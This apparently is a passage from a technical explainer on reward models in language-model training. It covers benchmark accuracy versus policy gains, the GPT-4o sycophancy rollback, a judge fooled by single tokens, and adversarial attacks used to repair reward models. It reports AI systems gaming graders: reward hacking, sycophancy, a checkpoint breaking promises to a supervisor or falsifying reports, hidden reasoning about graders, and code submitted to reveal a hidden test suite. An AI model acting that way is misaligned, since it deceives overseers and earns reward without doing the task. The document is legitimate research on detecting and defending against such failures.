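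Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on that scale, a reward model can have low variance for a particular policy if its scores vary mostly across answers that the policy rarely writes. The same reward model may separate another policy's answers well. In their experiments with public reward models, the one that produced the largest true gain depended on the initial policy.

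They also trained five reward models for a single policy, Pythia-2.8B, varying how many of the training comparisons used the policy's own answers. A sixth reward model ranked all answers exactly as the gold model did but with much smaller gaps between their scores. The table shows four of the six.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset |
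|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

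The negative correlations are partly due to the study's design, because one of only six reward models combined perfect accuracy with tiny gaps. Razin and colleagues note that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, since an inaccurate reward model is more likely to lower the true reward eventually. But choosing a reward model by its benchmark score can still lead to a poor choice. Of the five trained reward models, the most accurate on the dataset was the one that had seen none of the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

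*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case. A judge with 8 billion parameters did well on a fixed test but gave nearly the same score to all four answers in each of eight sampled groups. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose scores varied more, trained the best policy.

Small gaps do no harm in best-of-n. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best candidate, however narrowly it wins.

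### Which scoring errors change the policy?

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which individual errors matter to policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In their simplest case, each answer $y$ has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, and raising it makes the answer more probable. Training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big).$$

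The rate depends on how often the policy writes the answer and how far the answer scores above average.

An answer that scores below the initial average generally becomes less common during training. If its correct score is also low, the exact size of the error hardly matters. Such an error does harm if it makes the best answer less common.

Errors on very improbable answers also have little effect at first. Suppose the panda grader scores the paragraph about bears 1 and every other answer 0, and the language model initially writes that paragraph once in 1,000 attempts. If all other answers are individually rare, the equation implies that the paragraph's frequency takes about 500 units of time to double and about 1,000 to reach half of all output. If it starts at one in a million, reaching half takes about a million units. Best-of-1000 usually returns the paragraph that starts at one in 1,000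 without any training.

Shang and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose the learned and true rewards differ only on a set of answers $Z$, by at most $\Delta$. Train one policy on each reward from the same starting point. Up to time $T$, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers differ by at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$\pi_{\text{init}}(Z) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

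where $B$ is the largest length of the vectors that represent the answers. With $B = \Delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the initial probability must be below about $9\times10^{-7}$ for $T = 1$ and $4\times10^{-11}$ for $T = 2$. The guarantee therefore weakens very quickly as training gets longer. This is compatible with the exponential tilt, under which a rare false positive can eventually dominate.

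The condition applies to all wrongly scored answers together, which can be common even if each one is rare. The robot that opened the wrong drawer did so in 14% of its attempts before training, so this theorem would not have guaranteed that Robometer's error was harmless.

The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one. Shang and colleagues identify another error, giving a middling score to a bad answer that the policy writes more often than the best one. The policy may then settle on the bad answer for a long time, even though the reward model scores the best one higher.

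The same mechanism makes some errors helpful. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. By the equation above, $\theta$ initially rises about 26 times as fast for the mediocre answer as for the excellent one. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, and learning then becomes very slow because nearly all its output gets the same score. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would lead the policy directly to the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

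They found a related effect in a language model that had to satisfy two formatting constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half credit for each could teach the model only the easier one, while giving credit only for satisfying both could teach it both. This pattern had exceptions. The proofs cover only a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

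### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary ranking accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues propose a version that ignores some of the harmless ones:

$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\}\Big].$$

$S$ is the set of test examples, $y^+$ is the preferred answer, the $y_k^-$ are the rejected ones, and $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt. The reward model passes an example if every rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or that average.

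Suppose the policy's answers to the panda question score 0.38 on average, and the grader gives 0.2 to a preferred answer and 0.3 to a rejected one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because both answers score below the average and training should make them less common. If the rejected answer scored 0.5, both measures would count an error. Another variant gives more weight to examples whose answers the policy is more likely to write.

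To test these measures, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, running every combination three times. They used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, and took a separate reward model as the gold standard. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually led to a gain closer to the best available than choosing by ordinary accuracy.

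Even so, the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Weighting by probability did not consistently help, which suggests that errors on improbable answers were not the main reason accuracy predicted poorly here. The correlations are also uncertain because there were only 13 reward models. A correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so small differences between measures could be due to chance. Similar results with another dataset and another gold model make the overall pattern more credible.

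### Why do the studies disagree?

The optimization method explains part of the disagreement. The best prediction, 0.87, was for best-of-16, which uses only the order of the reward model's scores and can't move far from the initial policy. Wen and colleagues found a stronger link for best-of-n than for PPO with the same ten reward models, so differences in the studies' choice of reward models don't fully explain the contrast.

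When a policy trains on fresh answers, the reward model that scores worse on a benchmark can produce the better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested judges on short stories, comparing those that reason before giving a verdict with those that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at all five model sizes. But when each judge repeatedly compared a policy's new stories during training, the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the other peaked at 961. The gold evaluator that rated the policies was also a verdict-only judge, which may have favoured judges like it, and a limited follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive.

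Judges with similar benchmark scores can also reach the same verdicts for different reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with each of two judges whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. One policy kept improving and the other collapsed. On one benchmark, the judge used to train the policy that collapsed gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other judge. This is a single pair of judges, and another language model assessed whether their reasons were sound.

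The source of the test answers matters most when a reward model's errors are concentrated in particular kinds of answer. Wen and colleagues gained little from testing on the policy's own answers, but they used random label noise, which probably harms a reward model's judgment equally whatever the source of the answers. Shang and colleagues used public reward models with more varied errors, and examples from the policy's training set predicted their training results much better than *RewardBench 2* did. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) retrained a reward model on a policy's own checked outputs, which made it better at selecting image captions but worse on a benchmark.

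Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Personalized RewardBench* that their benchmark predicts both best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier ones. A close match between the test and the eventual use may explain this result too. The benchmark tests whether answers meet a particular user's requirements, and they judged the optimized policies by the same kind of requirements.

Even a test on answers from the policy being trained can go out of date during training. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited a reward model and used samples from the current policy to predict which edits would most widen the gap between learned and gold reward. Their predicted ranking correlated at 0.94 with the actual ranking over the first 30 training steps. By step 200, the ranking of their experimental edits had reversed, but the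 ranking of three ordinary upgrades had not. When they repeated the calculation on a partly trained policy, some of the predicted effects had grown or changed sign.

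## What has happened in real training runs?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reward signals behind the update and the tests it passed.

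### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested also favoured them on some prompts.

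Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.4 above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering one 0.6 higher. Adding one new signal with a quarter of the total weight leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Adding both, with a quarter each, puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.10. Testing the signals one at a time would not reveal this reversal.

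Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed evaluation sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

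Expert testers also talked with the model. Some worried about its tone and style, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good metrics and released the update because users had responded well to it. It later called this the wrong decision.

Unlike most tests of reward models, these tests had the advantage of examining what the policy wrote after training. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A policy that earns good ratings through flattery does well on both the A/B tests and the reward signal. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem with judges trained on the same data as the reward model.

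OpenAI noticed the problem from early use and feedback over the weekend after the release. It changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to trying new models early.

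This explanation is OpenAI's early assessment. The company did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

### A judge that accepted a colon

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that was exploited and reports its results on ordinary tests. The judge was a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It received a question, the policy's answer and a correct reference answer, and replied yes or no. Each yes gave the policy a reward of 1.

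In one training run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence from the initial policy surged. The policy was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar failure, in which a policy earned full marks for a sentence promising to solve the problem.

Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such fragments, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table compares the judges' false positive rates with their results on two ordinary tests. The first measures agreement with people on 500 answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The second measures accuracy on VerifyBench, a public benchmark for judges that use reference answers.

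| Judge | Agreement with people | VerifyBench accuracy | Average false positive rate | Worst false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 94% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 89% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 94% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 95% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 94% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The larger Qwen model, which was the judge in the collapsed run, did better than the smaller one on both ordinary tests but accepted the fragments about five times as often. On a harder version of VerifyBench, the smaller model scored slightly higher, 80.2% to 78.3%. GPT-4o scored almost the same as the larger Qwen model on the ordinary tests but was far harder to fool, so these tests give little indication of how a judge will treat an empty answer.

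Zhao and colleagues learned to test the judge on inputs such as a single colon because a policy had collapsed into writing them, though anyone could have tried these inputs before training.

Some obvious remedies were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the larger Qwen model's average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the smaller model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the larger model lowered its rate on school-level mathematics from 87.6% to 0%. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

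Zhao and colleagues proposed fixing this with more training data. They had a language model answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labelled it incorrect. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these sentences and 160,000 ordinary examples to make Master-RM-7B. None of the ten test fragments appeared among the added sentences, so the new judge had not simply memorized them.

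But most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM was trained from the same Qwen model on only the original 160,000 examples, and its average false positive rate was already down to 1.1%. The added sentences mainly helped in the worst cases. All these rates come from a fixed list of fragments that nobody had optimized against the new judge. Zhao and colleagues suggest also studying phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that signal self-checking.

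### What a few published cases can establish

These two cases show that a learned reward or judge can do well on ordinary tests and still reinforce bad answers in a real training run. They don't show how often this happens, or that the tests are useless. Suppose 1,000 reward models pass a test and 50 of them later fail under optimization, while 100 models fail the test and 60 of them would have failed under optimization. The risk is then 5% for models that pass and 60% for models that don't, which makes it a very good test. But developers rarely train a policy on a reward model that has failed its test, so nearly every failure that reaches the public would come from the 50 that passed.

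Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI could hardly have kept its sycophantic update quiet, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account. A company that catches a failure before release doesn't have to explain it. Outside pressure may also affect how much detail a company gives. In a blog post named after OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) recalls criticizing the first as "relatively thin" and welcomes the second as much more detailed. Successful runs rarely make news either, so the number of published failures could overstate or understate how common failures are.

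Repeated runs of the same experiment can fail in different ways. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model grade its own answers from 0 to 9 and trained it on those grades. All 60 runs used the same initial policy and the same prompts in the same order, with one of two wordings for the grading question. In some runs the model began claiming that it had feelings. Another outcome was that the model answered by simply stating its own top grade. Zhong describes this as a toy project, but it is a reason not to expect future failures to resemble past ones.

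### Does training teach a policy to aim at its grader?

The policy didn't need any notion of a grader in either incident, since training reinforces whatever scores well. A policy that works out what its grader checks could look for the grader's errors more deliberately. This would be closer to adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates its reward model.

When the grader and the developers agree, a policy that does what its grader rewards is hard to distinguish by its behaviour from one that does what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that is always at the right end of a level. The agent learns to run right, which looks the same as seeking the coin until somebody moves the coin.

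The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), separates them by changing what the model believes about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards behaviour A while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers B. The other copy's documents reverse this. If $R$ is how often a copy does A, the measure is

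$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader: A, other: B}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader: B, other: A}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive value means that the model follows the grader more than the other party. The documents have to set the two against each other because, in early trials with only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it.

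Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. They then applied it to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The preferences concerned trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to favour the grader grew during training, while comparisons between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but results on some other tasks were mixed.

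Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
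| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task did not make the late checkpoint less honest. It broke its promise about as often as it had before it learned from any documents. It became honest when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. The results were similar on a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

The documents described an automatic grader of code, and such graders often run fixed tests, so these results are only indirect evidence about learned reward models. Safety training might also change the behaviour. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but the effect may not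 be general.

Højmark and colleagues summarize related evidence from laboratory reports. According to Anthropic, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, so some of that reward had depended on the representation.

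Højmark and colleagues use "grader" for both learned judges and fixed checks, and some of their clearest examples of exploitation involve fixed checks. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted code designed to reveal a hidden test suite. For learned rewards, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and hide that it does so, then released it for auditors to practise on. Because they trained it to do this deliberately, it shows only that a language model can learn such behaviour.

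### Why varied training might favour grader-seeking

This behaviour may become more common as training covers more kinds of task. Suppose one trick raises the reward by 0.5 but works on only one kind of task, while working out what the grader checks raises it by 0.1 on every kind. If training uses two kinds equally, the trick adds 0.25 to the average reward and working out what the grader checks adds 0.1. With twenty kinds, the trick adds only 0.025, while working out what the grader checks still adds 0.1.

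*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy model, where reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. The variety required grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, expresses such arguments in measurable quantities. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. This creates a dilemma for developers, because adding tasks where exploiting a reward model's errors doesn't increase reward is a natural way to discourage a particular exploit, but the added variety could favour reward-seeking.

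Developers might be able to watch for this during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracked 15 internal features of a language model over 20 updates on school-level mathematics problems, and the Price equation accurately accounted for how they changed. The experimenters trained only the layers after the one they measured, so that a feature's score for a given text could not change. They did not identify what the features represented, so monitoring a policy for grader-seeking would also require finding a feature that reliably indicates it.

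## Can deliberate attacks find the weaknesses, and do the repairs last?

Zhao and colleagues thought of testing judges on a single colon only after a policy had collapsed into writing almost nothing. Developers would rather find such errors before they train a policy. One way is to train an attacker policy to find bad answers, then add those answers to the reward model's training data and retrain it.

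### An attacker built on disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues, who call their method Adv-RM, use a second reward model to decide which answers are bad. If the target scores an answer well and the second model scores it very low, at least one of them is wrong, and the method assumes that it is the target. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T(x),\\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

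Here $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ the second model's, both standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average target score of the initial policy's answers to the prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Below the threshold, the reward depends only on the target's score, so training first moves the attacker's answers above the threshold and then towards ones on which the two models disagree.

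The weight $\lambda$ is 8, 10 or 12. Suppose the two models score answer A 5 and 1, and answer B 1 and −2. With equal weights, A earns 5 − 1 = 4 and B earns 1 − (−2) = 3, so A earns more even though both models score it above average. With $\lambda = 10$, A earns 5 − 10 × 1 = −5 and B earns 1 − 10 × (−2) = 21. In a simulated test, the full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts under a strict criterion, compared with 16% with equal weights and 0% without the threshold.

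Bukharin and colleagues then keep one of the attacker's answers only if the target scores it above the threshold and $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the initial policy's answers.

They also checked whether disagreement indicates poor quality, and found that its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 on samples from the initial policy and −0.70 on the attacker's answers. Large disagreements are therefore useful for finding failures, but small ones carry almost no information about quality, which is an argument against ensemble methods that subtract every disagreement from a policy's reward.

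### The attacker and the ordinary optimizer

In the simulated test, the gold model had 70 billion parameters and the target had 8 billion. The table shows how often each source of answers fooled the target on 128 test prompts. The standard criterion counts every pair in which the target scores the worse answer higher. The strict criterion leaves out these errors when both answers are middling.

| Source of answers | Standard | Strict |
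|---|---|---|
| Answers to other prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Word substitution | 18.8% | 0% |
| Overoptimized policy | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Attacker policy | 100% | 100% |

Word substitution barely changes an answer's quality, so its successes probably came from pairs of answers that were about equally good. None of them met the strict criterion. A developer who had tested this target only on the first three kinds of answer would have found no serious error.

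Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three large reward models that were among the best on RewardBench. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judges disagreed with the reward model's preference.

| Target | Word substitution | Overoptimized policy | Attacker policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
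| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The attacks found a different weakness in each reward model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so developers would need to train a separate attacker for each reward model.

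Model judges can miss this kind of failure. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while the human judges confirmed 83%. Both models belong to the Llama family, which may explain part of the difference.

The overoptimized policy had trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, yet it often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. It was rewarded only for a high target score, which a good answer can also get. The attacker was rewarded mostly for a low score from the second model, so training pushed it toward bad answers. The attacker's success rate can therefore greatly overstate the danger of an ordinary training run. But a failure rate of about 20% is still serious, and some reward models do much worse under ordinary training. In the experiments of Tiwari and colleagues, for example, training against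 a process reward model drove accuracy to zero.

### From attacks to training pairs

To repair the target, Bukharin and colleagues pair each of the attacker's answers with an answer from the initial policy that has an above-average target score, and label the attacker's answer as rejected. Nobody checks these labels, so the method depends on nearly all the attacks being real failures. On the two Nemotron models, people did not find the attacker's answer worse in about a fifth of the pairs, so some of the labels used to repair those models would be wrong or arbitrary.

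The repair is to add about 1,000 pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and train a new attacker against it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the attacker's answers were too similar.

Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the simulated test, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the repair mainly delays the point at which further training does harm. This benefit would be hard to detect from RewardBench, where the score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0.

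Two rounds of repair tripled the compute, from 224 GPU-hours to 672. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 32 GPU-hours and training a policy takes 192. Each round of repair requires training another attacker and another reward model, which adds another 224.

RRM, a much simpler method, came fairly close to Adv-RM. It adds comparisons between answers to the prompt and random answers to other prompts. Those off-topic answers never fooled the target in the attack test, yet training the reward model on them made policy training considerably more stable. Examples that don't expose errors can therefore still help prevent them, perhaps by forcing the score to depend on the question. Adv-RM was even more stable, and developers could combine the two methods.

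### Cheaper and broader searches

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* describes REFORM, which doesn't need to train an attacker against the reward model. To find a false positive, REFORM starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences, so its answers are likely to be bad. At each step it takes the five most probable next tokens and picks the one that maximizes

$$r(x, y_{\le i}) + \alpha \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

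where $r$ is the score of the unfinished answer and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. REFORM also searches for good answers with undeservedly low scores, starting from a policy trained on the correct preferences.

Random edits and prompting a language model to change particular attributes of an answer both found false positives (bad answers with high scores) about as well as REFORM's search did. Those two methods failed only at finding good answers with low scores. When REFORM could choose from ten or more tokens, it found more false positives, but the text became less readable.

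To repair a reward model, REFORM makes variants of the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss and keeps those that reverse the model's ranking. The final dataset is about 10% larger than the original, whereas the version of RRM in the same comparison used eight times the original data. After the repair, accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so both drops could be due to chance. The repaired reward models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspellings.

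Policies trained on the repaired reward models were about as good as those trained on the originals, or slightly better. But the PPO runs used early stopping, so they don't show whether the repair delays overoptimization. The reward model had to be retrained from scratch, because fine-tuning the existing one on the new examples lowered its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, close to chance.

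Some of the examples could also create new problems. In one, the repaired model is meant to learn to prefer a refusal full of stray capitals and misspelled words to a harmful answer. The paper argues that a policy won't start writing this way as long as training keeps it close to a fluent initial policy. That constraint would not stop an attacker that isn't bound by it, like the one that wrote high-scoring gibberish.

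*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts that expose weaknesses in a policy and its reward model together. A language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a request. In one example, a forensics expert asks how to make a realistic deepfake to educate a jury. The same model writes a harmful answer and a safe one. A judge rates the policy's own answer for harm, and the reward model scores the two prepared answers. When a combination succeeds, ARES becomes more likely to choose its components and their categories in later attempts.

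Liang and colleagues repair the reward model before using it to train the policy, because a policy trained on the old reward model could earn reward for the same harmful answers. The first search found failures in 63.5% of attempts, and a second search after the repair found them in 4.3%. This drop applies to the kinds of request that ARES can compose. The method does not cover adversarial token strings, long conversations or tool use.

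ARES also directly compares random and guided sampling. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, the share of safe answers was 75% before the repair, 88% after a repair based on evenly sampled combinations, and 95% after one based on adaptive sampling. On StrongReject, another safety benchmark, the figures were 79%, 91% and 97%. On both benchmarks, random sampling gave about two thirds of the improvement that adaptive sampling gave. These results are for the whole system after a short training run, so they don't isolate how well the repaired reward model withstands optimization.

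### Frozen and updated reward models

Both Adv-RM and ARES freeze the reward model again after the repair. Early experiments with games suggest that problems start once the reward model is frozen. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compared reward models trained only on comparisons from the beginning of training with others trained on comparisons collected throughout. The first kind often led to bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, so they repeated the same volley endlessly.

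In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested reward models that had already worked. They trained an agent and a reward model together on each of nine games, using comparisons based on the game's real score. Then they froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside an updating reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse: its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed. Yet in most games, rewards learned from these comparisons had matched the real ones reasonably well on the play of a trained agent. The labels contained no human mistakes, so the errors must have come from what the reward model had learned about play outside its data.

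Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When they kept collecting comparisons, scores sometimes dropped temporarily, but new labels corrected the reward model once the exploit became common in the agent's play. An updated reward model needs to be accurate only on the agent's current behavior, so the final version can still contain errors that a new agent would find.

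Updating also helps with language models, though less completely. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward-model training and PPO, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelling answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. The gap between learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

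Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting from the initial policy worked best. By the fourth round, that reward model had four times as much data as the first, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first, which suggests that fresh answers help even without more data.

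Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly. Once that policy had overoptimized, better reward models could not correct it, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Gao and colleagues give a formula in which the benefit of several stages grows with the logarithm of their number, but they assume that each stage continues from the last. Wolf and colleagues found diminishing gains that look roughly logarithmic, but only the runs that restarted the policy achieved them reliably.

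Hand-written reward functions can be repaired in a similar way. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) repeatedly train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, and use these preferences to fit a correction to the reward. When the reward misorders a pair of trajectories, the correction could raise the better one's reward or lower the worse one's. Their method favours lowering, which corrects rewards that were too high without disturbing those that were already right. It matched or beat the alternatives on a set of reward-hacking tasks and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

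### Teaching a beginner

McKinney and colleagues investigated why a reward model that worked for one policy can fail for another. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of labelling and kept the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the first policy ran better, but new policies trained from scratch on the frozen reward model did worse. They ran reward learning ten times for each amount of training and trained five new policies each time.

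They suspect the comparisons were to blame. A policy that improves quickly supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model gets few examples of the steps between falling over and running, which a new policy has to go through. The same thing didn't happen in their simpler environments, so the explanation may not be general.

A second experiment used a small two-room world where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model could wrongly assign high values to that room. With a single reward model, some new policies did better than the first, but almost as many earned close to nothing. With an ensemble that averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the first. The ensemble made almost no difference to the first policy, so a developer watching only that policy would have seen no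 reason to use an ensemble.

Developers who repair a reward model by adding the latest policy's failures may therefore remove data that a new policy needs early in training if they discard the older comparisons. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by keeping all the data.

### Errors that all the models share

Averaging five models worked in the two rooms because their spurious rewards differed. Adv-RM also depends on differences between models, so the attacker gets little reward for finding a bad answer that both the target and the second model overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such answers. In their simulated test, the two models differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors. An attack that stops working after two rounds may have no disagreements left to exploit while the models still share errors.

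Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal shared errors. Ignoring constant offsets, write model $j$'s score as the true quality plus an error, $r_j = q + e_j$. For any function $h$ of the answer,

$$r_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

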